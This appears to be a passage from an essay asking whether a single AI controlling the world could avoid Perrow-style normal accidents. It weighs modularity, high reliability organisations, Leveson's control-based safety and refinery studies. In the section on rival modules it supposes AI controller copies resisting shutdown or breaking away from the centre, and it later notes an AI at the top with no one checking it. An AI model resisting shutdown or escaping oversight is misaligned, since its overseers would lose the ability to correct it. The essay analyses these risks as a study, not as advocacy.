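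Error correction ensures that machines store a plan accurately and carry it out as written, but the plan may still be bad. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which Finnveden and colleagues consider fair for small hardware faults but not for larger disruptions. They suggest taking a majority vote among AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, and using several sources to interpret the institution's goals to avoid a single point of failure. These measures would help against random drift, but less against a blind spot that every copy inherited from the same design.

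Finnveden and colleagues name alien civilisations, the eventual end of usable resources and universe-wide physical events as the main limits on such an institution, but not accidents that it causes itself. They accept that it may occasionally make mistakes, but expect it to adapt whenever it notices one. Their detailed discussion of threats deals with natural disasters and hostile actors. On hostile actors, they are mainly unsure whether hacks could cause worldwide problems in a centralised world that would not occur in a decentralised one. An accident might spread in the same way without any hacker.

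An institution could also survive without keeping people safe. Finnveden and colleagues dismiss biological pandemics as a threat to such an institution, mainly because AI doesn't run on biological hardware and an AI civilisation would not need humans. By the same reasoning, the institution could last a million years even if a famine in its second century killed most of humanity.

Williams and Yampolskiy cite an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that an accident's inevitability doesn't matter in practice if the accident is likely to take longer than the system's lifetime to happen. That may hold for a plant that will close in forty years, but a controller that runs for a million years would need an average yearly risk of catastrophe of no more than about one in ten million to keep the total risk below 10 percent. It would have the best chance if it stopped changing the world, because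 it would then meet few new interactions and could gradually learn the old ones. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability over millions of years, partly because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation.

### Building forecasts up from physics

Some people go further and argue that mistakes would almost disappear above a certain level of intelligence. A forecaster who relies on past records has little evidence to use when a combination of failures has never happened before. An extremely intelligent mind could instead start from basic physics. It would simulate atoms well enough to learn how molecules behave, use the results to build a model of molecules that needs less computation, and repeat the process for cells, people and eventually the whole world.

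A direct model of a million moving parts might have a million adjustable numbers, all of which the forecaster must estimate from observations. If the parts are identical, as water molecules are, a simulation can use the same few numbers for all of them. It then needs far fewer observations and is more likely to be right about situations that nobody has seen.

Even a controller that knew the laws of physics perfectly would have to measure the state of the world. From those laws it could predict that a reactor with blocked feedwater lines was in danger, but not that workers had forgotten to reopen the valves after a test. In some systems, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. Models that need less computation also leave things out. If a model of a tanker treats the seal around a shaft as perfect, it contains no route for oil to reach the engine room.

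Supporters of the simulation argument accept that a mind can't simulate a more intelligent one without in effect building it. A similar problem arises when a controller tries to simulate itself. Its decisions would affect nearly everything it tried to forecast, so a complete simulation would have to include the controller running that simulation, and so on without end. In practice it would use a simplified model of itself, which might leave out the errors it was prone to.

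To prevent an accident, the controller only needs to discover that a certain combination of events would be dangerous and install a safeguard. It doesn't need to know when the accident would happen, so a rough simulation may be enough.

### What AI has already found

AI systems already improve foresight in some areas. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The project, a collaboration with a company called Theorem, started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the tested programs would not crash on any input below a set size.

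According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), that size was 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs up to this limit has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all. A proof covers them all by reasoning about the program's structure, much as a proof in algebra covers every number. A controller might handle the enormous number of possible failure combinations in the same way.

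The guarantees apply to 239 test entry points and to a model of one type of processor and operating system. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a payroll program that passed could still pay everyone the wrong amount. Wayne (2026) gives the basic reason in *What TLA+ can and can't check*: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck.

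This is a serious limit for normal accidents, because designers have by definition not foreseen the interaction they would need to rule out. A controller could partly get around it by proving something broad, such as that water always covers the reactor core, without listing every way this could fail. But the proof would hold only for the controller's model of the plant. If the model left out maintenance crews who forget to reopen valves, the proof would not cover an accident they helped cause.

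Verified software has already failed at the limits of what its proofs covered. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the company Cryspen over a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal component it depended on. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, on Cryspen's website, that it is important to be precise about what such proofs guarantee, and announced clearer documentation.

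In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed but were not an immediate threat to the public. They reported them to the US government and now plan to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. This is strong evidence for the value of foresight, since AI found weaknesses that many systems shared and gave their owners time to replace the affected cryptography.

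The discovery also shows that a clean record proves little. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, yet they had missed these weaknesses. Ordinary software contains many more. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that an earlier Anthropic model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, but by 22 May 2026 the projects had adopted only 97 fixes. Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check the work. A controller could check and repair software without waiting for people, although each repair might introduce a new interaction.

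A controller that searched for flaws and found no more could not easily tell whether none remained or whether it was unable to find the rest. A second AI system, built differently and searching separately, would be a better test. Anthropic and OpenAI had that advantage with the cryptographic weaknesses, but a world run by a single system might not.

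## The case for one authority over a loosely coupled world

A controller that cannot find every dangerous flaw might still arrange the world so that each flaw does limited damage. It would keep final authority over all systems, but it would divide energy, food, transport and other systems into modules, which are parts with many internal links and few, well-defined links to anything outside them.

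Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep an "internal ecology" of different societies to replace some of the protection that rival states now provide. A superintelligent one might breed diversity with evolutionary algorithms, which generate variants and keep those that do well. He also warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid or prone to micromanagement, like a large human bureaucracy. But he claims only that such a singleton is possible. Diversity could also look wasteful for a long time. To avoid ruining the soil everywhere, for example, the controller would have had to keep some regions on methods that gave worse harvests for twenty years.

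### Near-decomposability and the watchmakers

In *The architecture of complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon made the classic argument that large systems can be divided into modules. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its subsystems are much stronger than the interactions between them. His example was a well-insulated building. The walls between its rooms let a little heat through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in a few hours, while differences between rooms last for days.

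Trouble in one region of a nearly decomposable world would therefore spread within that region first and reach the others later and in a weaker form. It would still reach them eventually, as the heat does, so somebody has to use the delay to repair the damage or close the link. A controller that thinks quickly should be good at this.

Simon also told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds a watch in one go, and if he puts it down to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 small assemblies, but an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

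If there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora finishes an assembly of ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent of the time. Simon concluded that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. He multiplied the ratio of these two probabilities, roughly 20,000, by 20, because Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption and Hora about 5. He then divided by 111, the number of assemblies Hora completes per watch.

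The answer is about twice too large, as the MIT computer scientist Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explains. Simon should have compared the work lost per finished assembly, not per interruption. If p is the chance of an interruption, adding one part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker must have all the earlier parts in place. The expected number of steps for k parts is therefore

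S(k) = T + T × S(k − 1), with S(0) = 0

With p = 0.01, this gives 2,316,257 steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of 1,973. At one step a minute, day and night, Hora would finish a watch in about 20 hours and Tempus in more than four years.

Even crude modules would help a great deal. If Tempus built his watch in two halves of 500 parts each, the same formula gives about 30,000 steps, which is 77 times faster than before. But each half has to stay together when he stops to answer the telephone. Similarly, a region is a stable module only if it can keep its lights on without its neighbours.

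The story is about building things, not about accidents in things that already run. Saltzer points out that Simon's thesis was about evolution, and held that the hierarchical systems survive as systems grow more complex. That doesn't mean a designer can impose a hierarchy on anything. Saltzer lists the weather as a large, complex system without one, and says meteorologists model it in layers only to make the calculation manageable. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's article, thought Simon was "a little optimistic" about the weak links between subsystems. Their effects are nonlinear, so a weak link can sometimes have a large effect that nobody can predict in any general way. This is close to Perrow's view that trouble starts in the few interactions that are not linear.

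### Modular and integrated software

Software is a good place to compare the two designs, because engineers can often build the same program either way. Perrow (2011), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, argued that integrated software endangers infrastructure more than modular software does. Integration is often cheaper and faster, because the parts share components and nobody has to design complicated interfaces between them. But it lets errors interact in unexpected ways and couples the parts tightly. Engineers can test a module by itself and then test its interfaces, but they can test an integrated program only as a whole.

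Perrow's main example was the software that controls power stations, chemical plants and similar sites. It was usually custom-built, thoroughly tested and reliable on its own. Companies then linked it to ordinary office programs, mostly from Microsoft, to use its data for accounting and other business purposes. The office programs were a much smaller part of the combined software, but their flaws could now compromise the rest and affect the plant. One expert told Perrow that only about 100 people in the United States understood both kinds of system, so few people were in a position to notice the problem.

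Perrow admitted that he could not prove his case against the office software, and that software failures had not yet had catastrophic consequences for society. He thought one reason was that most of the internet was still modular. Everyone must share a few standards for sending data and displaying pages, but below that people use millions of different combinations of programs, networks and security settings. A modular world might likewise have a few common rules at the top and a lot of variety underneath.

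Perrow reports a finding that is less encouraging for a world with a single designer. The management researcher Alan MacCormack and his colleagues measured how far a change in one component of a program affects the others. In five matched pairs of programs, scattered open-source developers produced loosely coupled designs, and single teams produced tightly coupled ones. People in one room can manage without the clean interfaces that people working far apart need. A world controller would need them even less, because all its copies could see everything the others were doing.

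But a single team can choose modularity. The developers of the Mozilla web browser rewrote it to make it less complex, and by MacCormack's measure the new version was more modular than a Linux system. So a controller could probably build a modular world deliberately, but might not end up with one by default.

### What a modular planet would look like

Each region would have a power grid that normally exchanges electricity with its neighbours but could disconnect and run alone. A region that usually imports 30 percent of its power would need idle plants to replace the imports, or a plan for which users to cut off first. Each region would also store enough food to last until help or the next harvest arrived. Where there is one harvest a year, that could mean nearly a year's supply.

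The controller would introduce global changes, such as new software or a new maintenance procedure, in one region first and then add another region each month. With twelve regions, a fault that appeared within a month would harm only the first. A fault that took a year to appear would already be in all twelve, so this kind of delay would not have helped with the soil. Protecting against such slow mistakes requires lasting differences between regions.

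Local controllers would need their own sensors, their own copies of the software and the authority to act when they lost contact with the centre. They would also need practice, so the central controller could occasionally cut regions off for a day to check that they coped.

Some existing systems already work partly like this. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reproduces an argument that people deliberately build utility grids, managed forests and personal computers in modules so that one failure does not spread to the whole system. By the same argument, regulators could split up banks to limit their size, so that a failure sets off a smaller cascade, or to limit their activities, so that losses in one line of business do not spread to another.

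Saltzer uses the internet's naming system to show how one authority can delegate. A central office created the name "edu" and left the names within it to someone else. That person gave "mit" to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which gave "lcs" to one of its laboratories, and the laboratory could then call a computer "ginger" without asking anyone. No single office could have named all 450 million computers then on the internet. Saltzer treats delegation and the stability that Hora's units provide as separate uses of hierarchy, and a modular world would need both. Each region would need its own food stores, for example, and the authority to open them itself.

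Mathematicians have worked out when separate controllers can do the job of a central one. *Modular Control of Discrete Event System* (2025) treats a power grid as a system that moves through sequences of events, such as a line failing or an operator cutting off some users. Let K be the set of sequences that the designers allow, and let θⱼ(K) be what K looks like from region j. The paper assumes that K can be rebuilt from these regional views:

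K = θ₁(K) || θ₂(K) || … || θₙ(K)

The symbol || means that the regions run side by side and synchronize on the events they share. When this holds, separate controllers can keep the whole grid within K if and only if each can enforce its region's part of K with the actions available to it.

Some rules fail the first condition. Suppose ten regions share a grain reserve of 100 tonnes, and the rule is that together they must never promise more than 100 tonnes. No region can tell from its own orders whether its next order would break the rule. The controller could give each region a quota of 10 tonnes, which the region can keep to without knowing what the others do. But then a region that needs 30 tonnes goes short, even if the others don't need their 90 tonnes.

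### What modules cost and where to draw them

Loose coupling generally takes more resources, and the quota is a small example. Suppose each of 25 regions needs a reserve of one million tonnes of grain to be reasonably safe from a bad harvest. Separate stocks would total 25 million tonnes. If harvests vary independently and by similar amounts, a shared stock of about five million tonnes would give similar protection, because good and bad harvests partly cancel and the total variation grows only with the square root of the number of regions. The saving is smaller if harvests tend to fail everywhere in the same year, and it depends on transport working during the emergency. This example doesn't settle whether a controller would keep maintaining the larger stocks, or how much connection between regions is best.

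The controller would also have to decide where one module ends and the next begins. Human designers find this hard. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, quote an account of how Intel designed its Itanium chip with a team of as many as 500 people. The team divided the chip into modules, and separate groups designed them without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When the project leader first put the modules together, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. Later, small changes to speed up the signals in one module forced other groups to redo theirs, and a single change could affect the work of several hundred people.

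Ethiraj and Levinthal then studied the problem by simulating a firm with 30 yes-or-no decisions to make. The decisions fell into five groups of six, with strong links within groups and a few between them. The firm did not know this and could divide the decisions into anywhere from one to thirty modules. In every round, each module's managers considered changing one decision and did so if it improved their own module. Performance could range from 0 to 1 and started at about 0.5.

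| Number of modules | Average performance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 |
| 5 (the true number) | 0.680 |
| 30 | between 0.565 and 0.575 |

Too many modules did far more harm than too few. When a firm had thirty, each manager ignored the effects on everyone else, so improvements in one place kept undoing improvements in another. A firm with a single module improved slowly but had reached 0.685 by round 1,000. Three or six modules did about as well as five, so the boundaries only had to be roughly right. Having too few modules was worse when firms did nothing except copy whole modules from each other, but when they also made their own changes, having too many was again worse.

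At the scale of a planet, a river that crosses the border between two controllers' regions could cause the same trouble. The upstream controller stores water to protect its power supply, the downstream one loses its irrigation and buys grain, and a third region runs short. Each decision looks like an improvement locally. Putting the whole river basin under one controller would solve this, but the basin may not cover the same area as the region's power grid or railways.

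Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers, who "lack omniscience", should lean towards integration when they are unsure. That advice fits a world controller poorly, because their model measures how well a firm improves and nothing in it can collapse. It therefore leaves out the main reason for wanting modules, which is to contain a collapse. The model does give a reason not to divide the world into thousands of tiny self-governing pieces. A superintelligence would probably draw better boundaries than Intel did. Even it may be unable to find the best possible boundaries, because nobody knows a method that solves this class of problem quickly in every large case. But the results for three and six modules suggest that it would not need the best ones.

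A controller would also inherit a world that wasn't designed to be modular. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) uses the term "modular native" for products and infrastructure that are modular from the start, and hypothesises that they are less risky to build than bespoke ones. If so, the controller might do better to build new regional systems than to divide the old ones. But the hypothesis is about whether projects turn out as planned, and a modular plant could still have accidents once it is running.

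### The controller as the hidden connection

Even well-drawn boundaries may fail to separate regions if the same AI controls them all. Suppose each of five regions has a 1 percent chance each year of losing its food system. If these failures were independent, all five regions would fail in the same year about once in 10 billion years. But if one in every hundred failures came from a mistake by the AI that hit all five, they would fail together about once in 10,000 years, a million times as often.

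Cascades could pass through the controller too. Suppose it responds to a shortage in one region by drawing on the stocks of three others, and then has to refill those from further away. Its own decisions have carried the shortage across the boundaries meant to contain it, even though no cable or railway failed. An engineer who looked for links between the regions on maps of pipes and power lines could miss this one.

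The controller could weaken the link by limiting what the centre can do, for example by making every global order wait thirty days and letting regions refuse orders that their own sensors contradict. An exception for emergencies would let the centre skip the delay when it mistakenly believed there was one. Without an exception, the world would have to wait thirty days even if a new disease required the same measures everywhere at once. The centre would also lack the final say during those thirty days, so authority would not be fully unified.

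Another remedy is to give the regions local controllers that are designed differently and trained separately. These controllers would be less likely to make the same mistake, but also more likely to disagree.

### Would the modules become rivals?

Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine Palladium, argues in its article *God Hates Singletons* that no singleton could hold such a world together. He writes that any large agent needs sub-agencies. Some exist because the work is specialised, as with armies and intelligence services. Others exist because the agent is unsure which of two approaches is better and can find out only by building both. These sub-agencies compete for space and resources, and Tivy thinks their practical incentives would be irreconcilable even if they agreed on ultimate values.

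States and empires contain such conflicts partly because they face enemies. A singleton has none, so Tivy expects that its factions would seek power over each other and that sooner or later some would fight. War would then destroy any values that did not help them win. He concludes that "Taking over the world is fatal." He thinks tighter control would not help, because a ruler who delegates loses touch as the system learns to evade him, and one who tries to do all the thinking himself can no longer keep his own mind coherent.

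The best reply is that Tivy reasons mainly from human institutions, whose members have interests of their own. Officials lose their jobs when an agency closes, and generals want promotion. Copies of one AI could start with the same goals and want nothing for themselves. If two copies disagreed about which energy technology was better, the controller could give each a fixed budget and trial period, and the copy whose technology did worse could shut down without resisting. There has also never been a world power without outsiders, so history offers no direct test of what would happen to one.

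This reply works better against selfish rivalry than against honest disagreement. A local controller convinced that its technology would save millions of lives might resist closing down because it cared about everyone. Regular resets would prevent some of this, but would also erase the local experience a controller needs when it is cut off from the centre. Identical copies are less likely than varied ones to become rivals, but more likely to make the same mistakes.

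AI researchers once hoped that agents could avoid conflict by reading each other's source code and proving that the other would cooperate. Tivy also thinks that results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem rule this out. Löb's theorem is, roughly, that a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An agent that accepts only proofs therefore cannot prove in general that everything its own copy proves is true.

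In the simplest case, though, the theorem helps. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they can find a proof that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The formal system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, and they do. Real controllers would be far more complicated, and nobody could prove much about how they would behave after years of learning. But agents can trust each other on good evidence that falls short of proof, as people do, so the theorems do not show that a singleton must break up.

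Even rare breakaways would matter. If each of twenty local controllers had a 0.1 percent chance per year of breaking with the centre, the chance that at least one did so within a century would be about 86 percent. One rebel region might be manageable, and might even do some good if the centre had made a mistake that the region refused to copy. Several at once would be harder to handle, and modularity makes them harder to restrain, because a region with its own power, food and controller can disobey and still function. The centre could keep control by making something essential, such as computer chips, in only one place, but then every region would again depend on a single factory.

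## Whether Perrow's theory is right about the systems it was made for

Perrow's critics question whether complexity and coupling are the right things to look at, as all these arguments assume. Some have studied organisations that seem to run complex, tightly coupled technology safely. Others think his categories are too vague to predict which systems will fail, or that ordinary mismanagement explains most of the accidents he wrote about.

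### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study high reliability organisations. Roberts suggested that an organisation qualified if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. The researchers observed air traffic controllers, electricity grid operators and the crews of two aircraft carriers, among others.

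Aircraft carriers were the hardest to explain. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) wrote that flight operations at sea had the most extreme conditions and the least stable environment of everything they had studied. Electric utilities and air traffic control rely on long training and stable teams. The Navy performed very well even though, as Rochlin and his colleagues point out in a passage reprinted on the website Remembered Sky, its crew was young and largely inexperienced, it replaced half of its managing officers every year, and it had to rebuild its working environment from scratch about every eighteen months.

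Perrow thought a complex, tightly coupled system would need central and local control at the same time. The aircraft carriers seemed to manage by shifting authority between ranks. Orders normally came down the chain of command, but in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini noted that even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. In a crisis, a shared safety culture was supposed to keep local decisions consistent. The crews also duplicated work. At least three people had control over setting the arresting gear, which catches landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversaw them.

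The organisational theorist Karl Weick and his colleagues put more weight on attitudes, such as a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to accept simple explanations. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives the example of a circuit breaker that trips in a cockpit. A pilot with this attitude would assume the aircraft had a real fault. The operators at Three Mile Island did the opposite when they got used to high temperature readings below the relief valve. *High reliability organizations* (2019) also lists learning from near misses and using simulation and imagination to work out how things might fail. A world controller could adopt all these practices, and if they are enough, tight coupling would not make its failure inevitable.

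### Sagan's near-accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons. This looked like a favourable case for high reliability theory, since the military had strict discipline, plenty of money and strong reasons to be careful, but there were still many close calls. In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. It had been circling there to watch over an early warning radar, so that if the base went silent, commanders could find out whether it had been attacked. There was no nuclear explosion, but if a bomb had gone off near the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber. They might then have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun, which was the kind of false alarm the bomber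 was there to prevent.

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow credits Sagan with two further reasons to expect accidents. People can process only so much information, and groups within an organisation pursue their own interests. In the nuclear forces, those interests made training ineffective and often kept people from learning from accidents. A controller made of copies of one AI might have far fewer rival interests, so this part of Sagan's argument applies poorly to it. Any mind can process only so much information, though a superintelligence's limit would be much higher.

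Sagan also argued that redundancy may do more harm than good. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a clear case at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. It broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Backups can also make people overconfident. The rocket joints on the *Challenger* space shuttle had two seals. According to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), the people who approved a launch in cold weather relied partly on the second seal. But the first seal's failure led to the second's, so the backup gave much less protection than they thought.

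Leveson and colleagues point out that Sagan's near misses could be evidence of either luck or good defences. The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion is also inconclusive. If the risk were 3 percent a year, there would be a 16 percent chance of no explosion in 60 years, but a 95 percent chance of at least one within a century.

### Vague categories

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues think the debate stalled because neither side defined its terms carefully. They point out that nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the most dangerous quarter of Perrow's chart but have good safety records, while mining and manufacturing are in safer quarters and have had many accidents.

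Some of this criticism doesn't apply to what Perrow claimed. Leveson and colleagues count refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing, but Perrow put chemical plants among the complex, tightly coupled systems he considered dangerous. He also expects mining to have many accidents, but ordinary ones in which a component fails. His theory is about system accidents, so the total number of accidents doesn't test it.

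Perrow gives little guidance, beyond lists of features and examples, for deciding which accidents count as system accidents and how complex each system is. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged complexity and coupling partly by how often a system had accidents. For example, if air traffic control had few accidents, he might have concluded that it must be fairly simple and loosely coupled, and then looked for evidence. He wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity" and that the scheme needed testing on systems he had not used to develop it.

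Perrow also gives each industry a single place on the chart, although engineers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make each design. According to Leveson and colleagues, spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs, yet Perrow puts space missions in the dangerous quarter. The chart also leaves out how hazardous a system is. A teddy bear factory is safer than a plant that makes toxic chemicals, even if the two are equally complex. A world run by one AI would therefore have no single place on the chart. Its power grid might be tightly coupled and its schools loosely coupled, and only some of its failures could kill many people.

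Leveson and colleagues are just as critical of the high reliability school. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. Controllers handle separate sectors with limited handovers between them, and aircraft fly far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert planes. Dulac and colleagues conclude that these cases support Perrow. They also doubt that carriers are unusually safe, since landing on one has a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

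The sailor's authority to abort a landing works because carriers usually operate where there is little other traffic. Calling off a landing is therefore almost always safe, and the sailor doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Stopping would often be risky for a world controller too. A local copy could safely cancel a rocket launch, but if it stopped a region's electricity or grain shipments as a precaution, people might die.

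La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about what they do, and that the technology is fairly stable. Carrier crews change constantly, as Rochlin and colleagues stressed, but the aircraft and decks have changed slowly. When Leveson and colleagues wrote, air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for thirty years because nobody had managed to introduce new technology safely. Safety was also nearly the whole purpose of many of these organisations, at least in peacetime.

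Leveson and colleagues found only one organisation that had clearly succeeded in putting safety first, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which aims to prevent submarines from flooding. It had no losses from hull failure in 45 years. But it deals with one kind of hazard, and flooding is bad for every other goal a submarine has. A world controller would have to trade safety against food, medicine and everything else people wanted from it. It could come close to complete technical knowledge only if the world changed slowly.

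### Safety as a problem of control

The high reliability school assumes that accidents won't happen if every person and part works reliably, and Perrow defines accidents as failures that spread. Leveson and colleagues think both confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that meets its production targets every day while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe. Safety doesn't require reliability either, since a plant that is never built is safe even though it produces nothing.

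The *Mars Polar Lander*, a NASA spacecraft, crashed even though all its parts worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was normal. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines. The designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a problem of control. Designers first state safety constraints, conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then work out who or what will enforce each constraint, what information the enforcer needs, and how its picture of the system could become wrong. An accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint adequately, whether or not a part has failed. At Three Mile Island, one constraint would have been that water must cover the core. The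 operators failed to enforce it because their picture of the system was wrong and they had no gauge that would have shown them the error.

Designers can enforce a constraint without foreseeing every cause of trouble. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink. Likewise, regional food stores would help a world controller no matter what had interrupted supplies.

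Safety measures also don't have to add complexity. Engineers can replace a dangerous substance with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong wire. Dulac and colleagues are unfair to say that Perrow considered only redundancy, because he also recommended smaller and less tightly coupled systems, and objected to storing spent fuel on top of nuclear plants when there was no engineering need for it.

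Safety does not always reduce efficiency, either. When Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's plans to return to the Moon, they found that rushing development made the design much less safe. It improved the schedule by less than 2 percent, because it led to more rework. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget.

This approach is difficult to apply to a world controller. Each level of an organisation sets constraints for the level below and receives reports from it. In the NASA analysis, these levels ran from Congress down to the engineers. A world controller would be at the top, so nobody above it would check whether it had chosen the right constraints or was enforcing them.

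### How few accidents fit the theory

Perrow himself did not count accidents such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger* as normal accidents, which leaves the theory with little to explain, and he accepted that component failure accidents are vastly more frequent. Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory applies to very few accidents, has ill-defined concepts and is of little use for policy. He also thinks that adding ideas about power and group interests, as Sagan did, replaces it with a different theory.

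In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) argues that even Perrow's main example was a management failure. He emphasises failures to pass on information, and the memo about Davis-Besse that sat in the manufacturer's offices fits his account well. Hopkins notes that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from the operators, and says that blaming management does this equally well.

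But management failures are easy to find in hindsight. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that released toxic gas after the Bhopal disaster. Government inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the release, and afterwards they called it an accident waiting to happen. Investigators also rarely examine plants that had the same faults but no accident, so it is hard to tell whether an ignored memo helped cause a disaster or whether most large companies have similar memos in their files.

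*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies two assumptions that may make Perrow's theory impossible to refute. The first is that a normal accident could still happen, however long a system has run without one. The second is that researchers can define the system so that a normal accident did or didn't happen.

The disagreement matters for a world controller because a superintelligence might be an excellent manager. If Hopkins is right, a controller that read every memo and acted on it would remove the main cause of major accidents, whereas Perrow's theory implies that some major accidents would happen even then.

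### Tests on refineries

Researchers have seldom tested the theory with numbers. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Frederick Wolf wrote that there had been very few tests since 1984, and presented one of his own. Sammarco explains in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* that Wolf measured complexity by modelling a refinery as a network of processing units, pipes and connection points, and estimating the largest number of states it could be in. Ten valves that can each be open or closed, for example, have 1,024 possible states. Wolf found that refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous substances, and more fires and explosions.

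*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that accidental releases were related to a refinery's resources. The result was significant at p = 0.01, meaning that a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance about 1 percent of the time if no real one existed. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A controller under pressure to meet ambitious targets might make similar decisions.

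Spending specifically on safety may not have the same effect. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which covers the same number of refineries and the same years, found no significant relationship between releases and capital spending on health, safety and the environment. But refineries with worse problems may have spent more, which could hide a benefit, and a modest effect might not be detectable in a sample of 70.

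The refinery studies fit Perrow's theory but don't test its central claim. A refinery with more pipes has more places to leak, so releases could rise with complexity even if failures never combined in unexpected ways. Most leaks are also far from catastrophic. Sammarco notes that Wolf's measure of complexity works only for refineries.

Sammarco instead ran a laboratory experiment in which thirty-two people did tasks on a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, with half starting on each. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Sammarco also calculated fifteen measures of complexity, such as the number of independent paths through a diagram of the system, and five of them correlated with people's ratings. This supports Perrow's claim that complexity confuses operators, but the experiment measured opinions rather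 than accidents and didn't test coupling.

Recent work, such as Barkett and colleagues' study of AI companies, has done more to extend the theory than to test it.

### How much of the theory survives

Perrow's boldest claim is that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have a serious accident however well people run it. The evidence doesn't establish this, and Perrow noted that systems change. Jet engines are less complex than the piston engines that came before them, and air traffic control became less tightly coupled once narrow routes and separation rules were feasible. He wrote that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had become more linear or more loosely coupled. Accidents may be inevitable if a design never changes, but people may improve it before the worst accident happens.

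If the bold claim were true of a world controller, no amount of intelligence could keep a tightly integrated world safe indefinitely, and the controller would have to redesign it. Perrow recommended redesigning, drastically reducing or abandoning the most dangerous technologies, but a controller could not abandon an essential system like the food supply.

The more modest claim that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents, other things being equal, has much better support. Leveson and colleagues accept it, engineers already use it when they design for safety, and both air traffic control and the refinery studies fit it. It would give a world controller a reason to avoid new connections unless the benefits are large enough. But it doesn't establish how much risk each connection adds, and leaks at 70 refineries are weak evidence about the risk of a worldwide famine.

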